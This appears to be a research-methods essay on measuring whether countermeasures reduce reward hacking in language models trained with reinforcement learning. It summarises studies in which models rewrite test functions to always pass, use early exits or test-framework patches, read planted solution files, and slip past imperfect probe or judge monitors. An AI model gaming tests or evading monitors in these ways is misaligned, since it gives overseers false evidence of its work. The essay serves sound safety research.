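- Retreat (roughly steps 10 to 25). The models mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems. They seldom succeeded, because the problems were too hard for them.
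- Successful hacking (from about step 25). The models went back to rewriting the tests, this time with functions that merely printed a message. Successful hacks then dominated the rest of training.

A rollout by Phi-4-mini at step 5 shows why the early attempts failed. The task was to decide whether two strings are exactly one edit apart, and the model wrote its own test function with three checks. One check expected "no" for "abc" and "abdc", although inserting a "d" turns the first into the second. The test failed, and the rollout earned 0.5 for compiling. At step 100, on a different problem, the model's test function only printed that all tests had passed, and the rollout earned the full 3.5.

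The step-5 rollout looks more like a careless attempt to write real tests than an attempt to cheat, though Wu and Tang count it as failed hacking because it replaces the official tests. If it was a careless attempt, the models already tended to write test functions in the early phase, and training only had to find a version that always passed. A model without this tendency might take much longer to reach the exploit.

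The way GRPO calculates advantages can explain the retreat. A failed attempt to rewrite the tests gets the same 0.5 reward as any other wrong program that compiles. If every rollout in a group gets 0.5, the group has no effect on the model. But if one honest solution passes, it gets an advantage of 3.9 and every failure gets −0.26. Rewriting the tests then becomes less likely, as long as it is more common among the failures than among the successes. Even a few honest solutions can therefore push the model towards solving the problems properly.

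The same arithmetic explains the return to hacking. On a problem that the model can't solve, a rollout whose test function always passes is probably the only success in its group, so GRPO reinforces it strongly. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts during the retreat also improved the model's understanding of what counts as passing. That is possible, but the same switch would occur if the model found the cruder rewrite by chance and GRPO then reinforced it.

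### Why the models went back to hacking

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because honest solutions earned them too little reward, and they tested this in two ways. First, they replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones but left the loophole open. Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never returned to hacking. Llama, which solved fewer of the easier problems, still returned to hacking.

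This comparison leaves some doubt about the cause, since easier problems differ from harder ones in other ways. For example, they need shorter programs, and the model's own tests for them may be simpler. The second test kept the easier problems and changed only how much the model could learn from solving them. The researchers capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, trying caps of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10. Each step had 256 rollouts, so the caps ranged from about 20% of the total down to about 4%.

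Lower caps shortened the retreat and made successful hacking happen earlier in both models, including Phi-4-mini, which had not returned to hacking on the same problems without a cap. The loophole and the model's initial ability were the same in every condition, so the cap must have caused the difference. It probably made hacking comparatively more attractive by removing some of the reward for honest work and by slowing the model's progress at the task, which would leave it with fewer honest successes later.

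A model's weakness can therefore raise or lower its hack rate. A model too weak to carry out the exploit stays at the floor, but one that can carry it out and is too weak to solve the tasks has more to gain from hacking than a stronger model would. Llama returned to hacking on the easier problems because it was the weaker programmer of the two. For a small model, hard problems and an exploit that takes one or two lines of code should leave the most room to test a countermeasure.

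### Two false floors

Wu and Tang's results point to two experiments in which the hack rate without a countermeasure would be low even though the model can perform the exploit and the loophole is open.

An experiment can produce a floor effect by stopping too early. Suppose a researcher trains Phi-4-mini on the harder problems with a countermeasure and stops at step 20. Successful hacks and attempts are both rare at that point, but they would also be rare without the countermeasure. The untreated model would have started to hack successfully if training had continued for another ten or twenty steps. Counting failed attempts would reveal the danger at step 5 but not at step 20, because by then the model has mostly stopped trying. The researcher has to continue the untreated run until hacking becomes common and then train the treated model for at least as long.

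Even that may be too short for the run with the countermeasure. A countermeasure that discards many rollouts, for instance, leaves the model with fewer examples per step and may slow all its learning. If hacking rises sharply at step 60 without the countermeasure and at step 120 with it, a comparison at step 100 makes a delay look like prevention. Deng and colleagues found that changing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also changed when hacking began, even though the learning rate is not a countermeasure.

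Their simulator could help researchers choose the length of a run. It gives each problem a probability of a correct solution, a hack or some other result, and it learns from real runs how each training step changes these probabilities. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller Qwen3 model, they predicted the median onset of hacking in the larger model with an error of about 11%, a smaller error than when they predicted it from five real runs of the larger model. But the simulator learns from reference runs in which hacking occurs, so it is little use for an exploit that the small model never finds.

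The other false floor occurs when tasks are so easy that the model gains little by hacking, as with Phi-4-mini on the easier problems. If the model solves a problem in 90% of rollouts, any success on it has an advantage of only about 0.33, less than a tenth of what a lone hack gets on a problem that no other rollout solves. Successful hacks would get little reinforcement even if they occurred. A countermeasure's apparent success here would not carry over to harder problems, on which the same model ended up hacking in nearly every rollout without one.

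A high rate of honest success in the untreated run is a warning sign of this kind of floor. A mixture of easy and hard problems needs more care because their order can matter. Deng and colleagues found that hacking began earlier when training started with easy problems than it did with many other orders. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later in training, when correct solutions are rare and compete little with a hack once the model has found one. A short test of a countermeasure on such a schedule could end while the problems are still easy, and so hit both false floors at once.

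## Measuring the hack rate without the countermeasure

When a model trained with a countermeasure rarely hacks, the countermeasure may have worked, or the hack rate may have been at the floor anyway. To find out which, researchers have to train the same model on the same tasks without the countermeasure.

### Four runs

A full test compares four models that start from the same weights:

| Run | Loophole during training | Countermeasure | Explanation it can rule out |
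|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Open | No | The model would not have hacked anyway |
| Treated | Open | Yes | The countermeasure makes no difference |
| Closed-loophole | Closed | No | Any training on these tasks leads to hacking |
| Untrained model | No training | No | The model already hacked before training |

Researchers should measure the hack rate of all four models with the loophole open, including the model that trained with it closed.

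The hack rate without the countermeasure determines the headroom, which is the most that the countermeasure could reduce hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reports hack rates with and without a penalty that keeps the model's predictions on the prompt close to those of a reference model. With the penalty, hack rates stayed under 3% on three tasks, compared with up to 100% under standard training. Each task has its own headroom, and the 100% applies only to the task with the most hacking.

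The closed-loophole run shows how well the model learns when honest work is the only way to earn the reward. Wu and Tang's Phi-4-mini solved 1.2% of the LeetCode test problems after training without a countermeasure, 12.0% with their most effective countermeasure, and 15.2% with the loophole closed. The countermeasure therefore preserved most of the honest skill that the model could have learned.

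The untrained model's hack rate matters most when behavior that counts as hacking is already common before training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a medical environment in which the model earns half the reward for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient's mistaken diagnosis. The model sometimes did this before any training, so the researchers judged countermeasures there by how far they lowered the rate rather than by whether any hacking appeared. The improved countermeasures lowered it by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of the closed-loophole model.

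An untreated run takes no more compute than a treated one, and the same untreated runs can serve as the baseline for every countermeasure tested in that setting.

### Assay sensitivity

Drug researchers face the same problem when two treatments give similar results, because that can happen if both work or if neither does. ICH's *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), a guideline for drug regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States, says that a trial must have assay sensitivity, which it defines as "the ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective treatment". A control group is meant to show what would have happened to the patients without the treatment, and a run without the countermeasure does the same for a model.

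A lack of assay sensitivity does more damage in non-inferiority trials than in superiority trials. A superiority trial tests whether a drug works better than a placebo or another treatment. If the trial is insensitive, it finds no difference, and nobody concludes from it that the drug works. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is not much worse than an established one, so a useless drug can pass if the trial is insensitive.

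A study that reports only a low hack rate after treatment has the same weakness as a non-inferiority trial, because an insensitive experiment also produces the result that counts as success. Adding an untreated run makes the study a superiority trial, in which the countermeasure has to produce a lower hack rate than no countermeasure. A clearly lower rate is evidence that the experiment was sensitive enough to detect an effect. ICH makes the same point about drug trials.

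The guideline also cautions about two substitutes for a proper control group, and both have counterparts in tests of countermeasures. One is to compare patients with their own condition before treatment, which ICH regards as having no internal control. The counterpart is to compare the treated model only with the same model before training. If the treated model hacks no more than it did before training, it may be because it would never have learned to hack, even without the countermeasure.

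The other substitute is a historical control, a group of patients from an earlier study. ICH considers this usable only in unusual circumstances, such as when the course of the disease is predictable. An unmitigated hack rate taken from someone else's paper is a historical control, and hack rates are not very predictable, since small differences in the prompt or the training set-up can change them.

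ICH also notes the advantages of including a treatment already known to work alongside the placebo. In a test of countermeasures, this could be a penalty based on a perfect detector of hacks. If that penalty lowers the hack rate and a new countermeasure doesn't, the new countermeasure failed in an experiment that could have detected a success.

### A benchmark with all four runs

Wong and colleagues first released their coding environment and a benchmark of countermeasures in December 2025. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems. Each run lasted 200 steps of 256 rollouts. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but not that the model could replace this function by defining its own.

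The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it passed the model's own version of run_tests() but failed the real tests. They recorded failed attempts separately, along with correct solutions that also replaced the function. For the final evaluation, they gave the function other names so that a model's answer would not count as a hack just because the model had memorised "run_tests".

Before training, hacks and failed attempts to hack together made up 0.09% of rollouts. In the untreated runs, the model learned to hack within about 80 to 100 steps, and by the end it hacked in about 79% of test rollouts. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but also replaced the test function. Models trained with the loophole closed hacked in about 0% of rollouts, even though the loophole was open during the evaluation.

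These figures leave 79 percentage points of headroom and make the other explanations unlikely. The model almost never replaced the tests before training, and training on LeetCode problems with the loophole closed did not change that. However, the training prompts in the closed-loophole condition also left out any mention of a test function. The mention alone can't explain the hacking, since the untrained model almost never replaced the function even when the prompt named it.

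The researchers also tried a more detailed prompt, which explained that run_tests() checks the answer and raises an error if a test fails. After training with this prompt, the model hacked in about 21% of rollouts instead of 79%. They did only one run with this prompt, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But if only the treated run had used the detailed prompt, a useless countermeasure could have received credit for the 58-point drop.

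### What the countermeasures achieved

The benchmark tested penalties, screening and inoculation prompting, with three training runs for each version. When a monitor flagged a rollout as a hack, the penalty cancelled its reward for a correct solution, while screening left the rollout out of the update. The researchers combined both methods with five monitors:

- a perfect monitor based on the real test results
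- the same monitor with some of its verdicts flipped at random, so that it was 90% accurate
- a version with more flipped verdicts, which was 70% accurate
- a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity
- another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge

With the perfect monitor, the hack rate was about 0% under the penalty and 0.9% under screening, so the experiment could detect the effect of a treatment known to work. Both sets of models also solved slightly more problems than the closed-loophole models, which means avoiding hacks did not require giving up on the task.

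Imperfect monitors gave less consistent results. None of the three runs learned to hack when the probe triggered a penalty, but one of three did when the probe was used for screening, and two of three did when the judge was used for screening. With the 90% accurate monitor and a penalty, the hack rate averaged 15%, but only one of the three runs learned to hack.

That average is misleading because most runs in the benchmark either showed no hacking or reached a hack rate of 40 to 60%. One run at 45% and two at zero would average 15%, even though none of the three would have a rate near 15%.

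The rewards explain why a breakout was possible with the 90% accurate monitor. A hack that the monitor caught still earned 0.5 for its format, and a hack that it missed earned 3.5. The average reward for hacking was therefore

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

A wrong answer earned only 0.5, so the model still gained by hacking on problems it couldn't solve. The incentive was the same in all three runs, but hacking became common in only one.

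Inoculation prompting gave modest, inconsistent protection. Once the researchers removed the training prompt, some models rarely hacked and others hacked almost all the time. The most protective prompt told the model to pass the tests and described the loophole, but it also reduced honest coding skill the most.

Tests of inoculation prompting need an extra check, because it can have an effect only if the model hacks during training. In one run, with a prompt that only told the model to pass the tests, the model never learned to hack. A low hack rate after such a run can't be used to judge whether inoculation works, so researchers have to report the hack rate both during and after training.

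### When the untreated run does not reproduce

After the benchmark's release, one reader ran the published code without a countermeasure and saw almost no hacking. The researchers offered to help find the cause, but the public discussion ended without an explanation. Another reader reported that the environment worked, although some rollouts in that test came from a model that had already learned to hack.

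Wu and Tang provide better evidence that the high rate is reproducible. They trained Qwen3-4B in a similar environment of their own and measured an unmitigated hack rate of 79.0%, almost the same as in the benchmark. The rate for Qwen3-8B was 75.2%. The reader's result may therefore have come from a fault in the set-up or an unnoticed difference.

If the reader had added a useless penalty and compared the result with the published 79%, the penalty would have seemed to remove nearly all hacking. The reader's own untreated run showed that the hack rate in this installation was already near zero. A published hack rate is a good reason to choose an environment, but testing a countermeasure still requires an untreated run on the same machine with the same code.

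### The same countermeasures with and without headroom

Wu and Tang tested each of four countermeasures in two sets of runs. The model could rewrite the test function during training in one set but not in the other. They then gave every model write access and measured its hack rate, so the two sets differ only in whether the model had the opportunity to learn the hack.

Three of the countermeasures use a "shortcut direction", a pattern in the model's internal activity. It was found by comparing that activity on pairs of sentences that were alike except that one expressed an intention to take an illegitimate shortcut. Generation-time suppression removes the pattern while the model writes its training rollouts. Advantage Modification instead lowers the reward of rollouts in which the pattern is strong, before GRPO calculates the advantages. Its additive version subtracts an amount that doesn't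 depend on the size of the reward, and its multiplicative version subtracts a proportion of the reward. The fourth countermeasure is a penalty based on Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict.

The table gives the hack rates after training.

| Countermeasure | Llama, access in training | Llama, no access in training | Phi, access in training | Phi, no access in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 1.9% | 99.9% | 2.5% |
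| Generation-time suppression | 53.4% | 1.0% | 72.3% | 5.3% |
| Judge penalty | 23.6% | 1.6% | 31.6% | 2.9% |
| Advantage Modification, additive | 47.8% | 1.2% | 64.8% | 4.9% |
| Advantage Modification, multiplicative | 15.1% | 1.8% | 24.9% | 2.7% |

For Llama-3.2-3B, suppression was the weakest of the four methods when the model had write access in training, lowering the hack rate from 78.9% to 53.4%. Without write access in training, the ranking of all four methods reversed, and suppression appeared to be the best, lowering the rate from 1.9% to 1.0%. The multiplicative method removed 81% of the hacking when the starting rate was high but only 5% when it was near zero.

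Relative figures make this floor harder to notice. Suppression lowered the hack rate by 47% for the Llama models without access in training and by 32% for those with access. The 47% reduction was a change of 0.9 percentage points, so a paper that reported only "hacking fell by almost half" would make the method look better than it did in the experiment where the hack rate had real room to fall.

In Phi-4-mini, by contrast, all four countermeasures seem to increase hacking slightly without access in training, and suppression seems to double it, from 2.5% to 5.3%. This is also weak evidence, because suppression appears to halve hacking in one model and double it in the other, as might happen if chance accounts for much of the difference.

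Both models learned to hack in most rollouts when they had write access in training, so weakness does not explain the low rates in the no-access runs. Without access, the models could not learn that rewriting the tests earns reward. A researcher could make the same mistake with a much stronger model by closing the loophole during training and opening it only for the measurement.

Wu and Tang did not make this mistake. They used the no-access runs to check whether the countermeasures interfere with ordinary training, and they found no meaningful loss of coding ability. Training with the countermeasure and a closed loophole is therefore a useful fifth run. Its hack rate should not be used to rank countermeasures, but its task scores show how much, if at all, a countermeasure reduces performance when there is no hacking to prevent.

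### How many rollouts

Even a treated model that never hacks in a test may have a hack rate above zero. If its true hack rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no hacks in *n* independent rollouts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper 95% confidence bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a model produces no hacks in 300 rollouts, the upper bound on its hack rate is about 1%. With no hacks in 30 rollouts, the sample size at each level of the Wordle experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, the bound is nearly 10%.

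How much the 300 clean rollouts show about the countermeasure depends on the model's hack rate without it. If that rate is 79%, a rate of at most 1% with the countermeasure means that it removed nearly all the hacking. If that rate is 0.5%, the model would produce 300 clean rollouts 22% of the time even without the countermeasure.

Detecting a partial reduction takes many more rollouts when hacking is rare. Let *p*₁ be the hack rate without the countermeasure and *p*₂ the rate with it. A standard approximation for the number of rollouts needed in each condition is

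*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of finding one when none exists. In every row of the next table, the countermeasure halves the hack rate.

| Without countermeasure | With countermeasure | Independent rollouts per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | about 20 |
| 20% | 10% | about 200 |
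| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | about 23,500 |

The countermeasure has the same relative effect in every row, but the experiment in the last row requires more than a thousand times as many rollouts as the first. By the same formula, about 50 rollouts per condition would be enough to detect the effect of suppression on Llama with access in training, while detecting the apparent effect without access would take about 2,800.

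In principle, a researcher can overcome a low hack rate with a large sample, as long as the rate is not zero. Finding a setting where the model hacks more often without the countermeasure usually takes fewer resources.

### How many training runs

The formulas assume that the rollouts are independent, but rollouts from one trained model are not. If the model discovered the exploit during training, most of its test rollouts may be hacks, and if it didn't, there may be none. Testing 300 rollouts from one model therefore gives a good estimate of that model's hack rate but little information about the rate another training run would produce.

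Treated runs can all avoid hacking by chance, so the number of runs needs its own calculation. If untreated runs learn to hack half the time and the countermeasure does nothing, three treated runs will all stay clean 12.5% of the time (0.5³), and five will all stay clean about 3% of the time. If none of three treated runs hacks, the upper 95% bound on the share of treated runs that would hack is still 63%.

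The calculation so far takes the untreated share as known, but researchers have to estimate it from a few runs. Suppose all three untreated runs hack and none of the three treated runs does. If the countermeasure had no effect, all three hacking runs would still fall in the untreated group one time in 20. If one treated run also hacks, as with the 90% accurate monitor in the December 2025 benchmark, a split at least that favourable to the countermeasure would occur by chance one time in five.

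The benchmark's evidence that penalties work better than screening is also weaker than it looks. Each method was run three times with each of five monitors, and the hack rate rose above 20% in 4 of the 15 screening runs and 1 of the 15 penalty runs. If the two methods were equally good, screening would do at least this much worse by chance about 16% of the time.

The researchers' significance tests averaged the results for each problem over the three runs and then compared these averages across the 113 test problems. Such a test can show that two particular sets of trained models behave differently, but not that three new runs would give the same result. The researchers warned that a single run would often have led to the wrong conclusion. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, which studies the same kind of coding loophole and a medical one, also names variability across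 training runs as a challenge.

In their later study, Wong and colleagues used ten runs per condition, including the untreated and closed-loophole conditions, and doubled training on the coding problems to 400 steps. Their main measure was the share of runs in which the model hacked. A run counted as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers, or if the model's share of correct answers fell below half the untrained model's share. The second rule prevents a countermeasure from being counted as successful when the model has stopped doing the task.

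All ten untreated runs hacked on the standard set of problems, but only 60% did on an easier set. If the countermeasure had no effect, three treated runs on the easier problems would still all avoid hacking 6.4% of the time, and ten would do so about once in 10,000 times.

In December 2025, all three runs with a probe-based penalty stayed clean, but in the larger, later study, most runs with a simple probe penalty hacked. The difference could be due to chance, but the new probe was also trained on examples from outside the coding environment, and the training runs were longer. Probes trained on hacks from the same environment did suppress hacking. Still, three clean runs were weak evidence that probe penalties work in general.

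When training runs either stay clean or hack in at least 40% of rollouts, 30 rollouts are plenty to tell which, because a model that hacks 40% of the time would almost never produce 30 clean rollouts in a row. After that, a researcher with a fixed budget learns more from training another model than from sampling the same one again.

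## Planting exploits so that the opportunity is real

When an untreated model almost never hacks, a researcher can switch to a stronger model or harder tasks, or can keep the model and make hacking easier for it. Seeding means supplying a loophole, or knowledge of an exploit, so that the model can hack during a test. A researcher can build a loophole into the environment, describe the exploit in the prompt, train the model on documents that mention it, or fine-tune the model on examples. These methods raise different factors of the hack rate, and each distorts the test differently.

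### A loophole in the environment

Planting a loophole ensures that one is open, so the first factor is not the problem. It also makes exploits easier to detect, because a researcher who knows where the loophole is can record every use of it. But the model still has to find the loophole and exploit it.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* planted bugs in the code of several games. Its version of Wordle accepted guesses of fewer than five letters and filled the gaps with the correct letters. Its Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks, allowed a larger disk on top of a smaller one. The researchers had to adapt each bug by hand to its game. A file containing the answer is easier to plant in many tasks at once.

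Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted exploits in the 89 tasks of Terminal Bench, a well-known set of coding and command-line problems. They added an "admin" folder to the files the agent can reach. It holds the task's reference solution, the tests that will grade the agent's work, and a short note. Monitoring software logs every read or write of the planted files as it happens, and a single access counts as a hack. A script makes these changes, so other researchers can convert any task in the same format.

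Leaks of this kind also occur by accident, as with the repository histories and leftover code copies in *Maco-RL*. *MiMo-V2.6* describes how building a project with the correct patch already applied can leave traces of the solution behind. A planted solution file is therefore fairly realistic, although accidental leaks are usually less clearly labelled.

Roth and colleagues describe the note in the folder as indicating that agents should not explore it, but the text they reproduce only explains what the files are for. An agent that opens them may not realise that it is breaking a rule. In one run without any warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report, and offered to redo the task without them. The run still counts as a hack, which is reasonable because its score no longer measures whether the agent could solve the task unaided. But a countermeasure might reduce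 such cases only by making the rules clearer, which would be little evidence of its effect on an agent that knows it is cheating.

The monitoring also misses any hack that doesn't touch the planted files, so the researchers treat their rates as lower bounds. They used a version of Terminal Bench with 28 tasks revised after community review, which should leave fewer accidental loopholes. If some remain, a countermeasure could lead an agent to switch from the planted loophole to an accidental one, and the measured hack rate would fall even though the agent hacked just as much.

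### Five agents and five prompts

Roth and colleagues ran five agents on all the tasks, first with the original prompt and then with four different warnings. The vaguest warning mentioned a possible vulnerability and asked the agent to avoid it. The next mentioned an information leak, the third prohibited access to files with solutions or tests, and the last prohibited reading the contents of the admin folder. These are the hack rates:

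| Model | No warning | Possible vulnerability | Information leak | No solution or test files | No reading of admin folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

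For every model except Gemini, the vaguest warning cut hacking by about half, and more specific warnings removed most of the rest. These models all hacked in at least 22% of unwarned runs, a rate high enough for the differences between warnings to show.

Gemini hacked more with the vaguest warning than with none. In its reasoning during one run with that warning, Gemini considered whether using the reference solution might be the vulnerability in question and concluded that it was a valid way to solve the problem. The increase could be due to chance. If the runs are independent and the warning had no effect, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 11% of the time.

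The benchmark at least made it possible to see an increase. Some other tests of reward hacking could not have shown one.

### Room in both directions

Roth and colleagues also tested the other four models on two existing benchmarks. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the task description, so a model can pass only by writing code that treats the test cases specially. All four models hacked 78 to 100% of these tasks. On EvilGenie, where most problems have an honest solution, they hacked at most 2% of the time in samples of 100.

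The models' weakness can't explain their low hacking rates on EvilGenie, because the same models special-cased tests on ImpossibleBench almost whenever passing required it. They probably had little reason to special-case tests on EvilGenie problems they could solve. A test of a countermeasure on EvilGenie would still have a floor effect.

ImpossibleBench has the opposite problem, a ceiling effect. If a model already hacks every task, an increase like Gemini's would not show, and a countermeasure that makes hacking more likely would look useless rather than harmful.

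A ceiling can also hide a countermeasure's partial success. Suppose an agent gets ten chances to hack during a rollout and takes each one with a probability of 50%. It hacks at least once in 99.9% of rollouts (1 − 0.5¹⁰). A countermeasure that halves the probability to 25% lowers this rate only to 94.4% (1 − 0.75¹⁰).

A high untreated hack rate is still less of a problem than a low one. Wu and Tang's Phi-4-mini hacked in 99.9% of rollouts without a countermeasure, and the experiment still separated four countermeasures clearly because all had large effects. But researchers need an untreated rate well below 100% to notice a countermeasure that increases hacking. With a planted file, they can adjust the rate, for instance by hiding the file deeper in the file system.

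The two older benchmarks also can't replace a test with planted solutions. Among the four models, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench and least often on ImpossibleBench.

### A description in the prompt

A model can't use a loophole if it never comes up with the exploit. The simplest remedy is to describe the exploit in the prompt, which mainly raises the chance of an attempt. The description can also raise the chance of success if it includes details the model would otherwise get wrong.

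In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, the prompt described three exploits: early exits, always-equal objects and patches to the test framework. The researchers combined this description with five framings, from a request to hack to a statement that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do so. They trained four models with 7 to 14 billion weights for 500 steps on hard programming-contest problems. Under every framing, the share of programs that passed the flawed grader rose while the share that passed a stricter one stayed near zero, so almost all the passing programs were hacks.

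The problems were so hard that honest solutions rarely earned the reward, and the same description might have produced much less hacking on easier problems.

The description also affected which exploit the models learned. When the prompt described all three exploits, the models mainly used the early exit. Testing a countermeasure in this setting would therefore mostly measure how well it works against early exits, even though the environment allowed two other exploits.

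The prompt's framing can also change how easy hacks are to detect. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B openly acknowledged 98% of its hacks in its written reasoning when the prompt requested hacking, but only 0.7% when the prompt prohibited it. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would therefore look far better in a test that requests hacking than in one that prohibits it, even though the exploits are the same.

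### Documents about the exploit

Most real training prompts don't list exploits. Researchers can keep exploits out of the prompt by first teaching the model about them through further training on synthetic documents. The resulting model resembles one that read about testing software during its original training.

In March 2026, a team at the UK AI Security Institute described an attempt to reproduce a 2025 Anthropic experiment of this kind with open models. They kept the same three exploits and tested the 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Olmo 3 and the 20 and 120 billion parameter versions of GPT-OSS. The team first trained the models on about 70,000 invented news articles, research papers and blog posts that described the exploits. They then gave the models brief, ordinary instruction training, followed by reinforcement learning on programming problems with a prompt that didn't mention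 hacking.

The documents taught the models about the exploits. When the team asked general questions about reward hacking, the trained models mentioned one of the three exploits 25 to 30% of the time, compared with 0 to 7% for the original models. But before reinforcement learning, and without a hint in the prompt, the trained models still hacked very rarely, and the original models never did.

During reinforcement learning, both Olmo models learned to hack in both of their runs, while neither GPT-OSS model did in either of its runs. When the prompt also described the exploits, all four models learned to hack.

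The GPT-OSS models could therefore carry out the exploits but had probably been too unlikely to try them. GPT-OSS-120B is also much larger than either Olmo model. The difference may come from earlier training, since OpenAI had already trained the GPT-OSS models as finished assistants, while the Olmo models started from checkpoints without that training. A researcher who tested a countermeasure on GPT-OSS-120B after the document training would have found no hacking and might have credited the countermeasure. Asking the model what it knew about the exploits would not have revealed the problem, because it had learned about them from the documents.

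With seeding documents, the exploit used also depends on the model. In *Transmissible Strategy*, the documents covered all three exploits, but Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B favoured the early exit, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B favoured patches to the test framework. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B took up the early exit later and used it less. A countermeasure that detects only early exits would look effective on Gemma and nearly useless on the larger Qwen model.

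The two Qwen models also hard-coded answers to the test cases, an exploit the documents did not cover. Researchers who plant exploits may be tempted to look only for those. Here, the researchers counted a hack only if their detector found one of the three planted exploits in a program that passed the flawed grader and failed the strict one. This rule is reliable for the exploits it covers, since a manual check of 400 programs labelled as hacks confirmed every one. But the strict grader used the same test cases, so hard-coded answers passed it and did not count as hacks.

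### Examples of the exploit

Fine-tuning on examples of an exploit shows the model how it is used, which can make the model more likely both to attempt the exploit and to succeed. In Khalifa and colleagues' study, the examples got into the data by accident. The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini solve about 16,000 number puzzles and kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test. When o4-mini couldn't find an answer, it occasionally rewrote the test instead, and about 1.2% of the solutions they kept (roughly 190) were hacks.

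Without the examples, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B had not learned to hack during reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on data that included them, both models still started with a hack rate near zero, but they began exploiting the loophole within 100 steps and eventually hacked in most rollouts. When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero throughout, so the small share of hacks in the data had created nearly all the headroom for measuring a countermeasure's effect.

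The same data did not work on every model. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked. Llama-3.1-8B did learn to hack from descriptions and documents in the other study, though with different exploits and tasks. One failed attempt at seeding is therefore poor evidence that a model can't hack.

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the resistant models had seen too few hacks by making datasets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B now reached a hack rate of about 80% with all three datasets, and it got there sooner when the share of hacks was larger. The 5% dataset contained 100 hacks, which was fewer than in the original data, but it also contained far fewer honest solutions. For this model, the proportion of hacks seems to have mattered more than their number.

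With Qwen2.5-3B, the 5% dataset produced a hack rate of only about 19%, while the same model had reached about 60% through reinforcement learning without fine-tuning. The comparison is rough, but the honest examples may have made the model better at the puzzles and left it less to gain from hacking. Fine-tuning on a mixture can lower the hack rate it is meant to raise, so researchers should compare the seeded model with an unseeded one before testing anything on it.

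Which tasks contain the hacks may also matter. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to estimate how strongly a reinforced hack on one problem increases hacking on the others. The hacks that spread most were not simply the most common ones, so two seeds with the same number of hacks could differ in effect.

Examples also teach a particular way to hack. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B virtually always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned without examples, left the test alone and changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. Making the test file read-only would have stopped nearly all of the 7B model's hacks and none of the 3B model's. The models also differ in size, so the examples may not fully explain the difference, but the example hacks from o4-mini did include rewriting the test.

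### When a warning teaches the exploit

A prompt that says "do not end the program early with a success code" both prohibits an exploit and describes it. This may reduce hacking in a model that already knows the exploit, but it gives the idea to a model that would never have thought of it.

This happened in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments. The prompt that described the three exploits looks like a countermeasure because it also told the models not to use them, but it led the GPT-OSS models to hack. With the document training alone, these models never learned to hack. Both did learn in another set of runs, where a configuration error combined the document training with this prompt.

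Specific warnings had the opposite effect on Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench, where they nearly eliminated hacking in four of the five agents. Those agents were already finding the folder without help, so the warnings gave them little new information about how to hack. The test also involved no reinforcement learning. A prohibition that reduced hacking to one rollout in 1,000 would be an excellent result in an evaluation, but a training run with 51,200 rollouts would still contain about 51 hacks for the algorithm to reinforce.

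Even without training, a detailed prohibition can draw a model's attention to a gap in its wording. When the prompt prohibited reading the contents of the admin folder, GLM-5.2 ran the solution and test scripts in one task and reasoned that this might be allowed because the instruction only mentioned reading.

A prompt that prohibits an exploit also reveals it, so researchers need two untreated conditions to separate these effects. Comparing the prohibition with a neutral description of the exploit shows what the prohibition adds. Comparing it with the ordinary prompt, which doesn't describe the exploit, shows whether developers would be better off saying nothing. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy* included the neutral description, and its prohibitions delayed hacking and reduced it modestly. That result can't show whether the models would have hacked less with no description.

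Inoculation prompts can also seed hacking. Khalifa and colleagues used a prompt to tell models that they could override the test function to always return true, and the models then hacked in nearly every training rollout. This guarantees some hacking for inoculation to act on. But if the untreated model never receives the same information, the two runs differ in both the information the model has and whether it has permission to hack.

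### Known and undiscovered exploits

The main objection to seeding is that it tests whether a countermeasure suppresses an exploit the researcher already knows, while developers mostly need protection against exploits they have not thought of. Roth and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol never hacked when a prohibition named the folder, but hacked in 15.9% of runs when given a general warning about an unknown vulnerability. They regard the general warning as the more realistic test, because developers can't name a loophole they haven't found.

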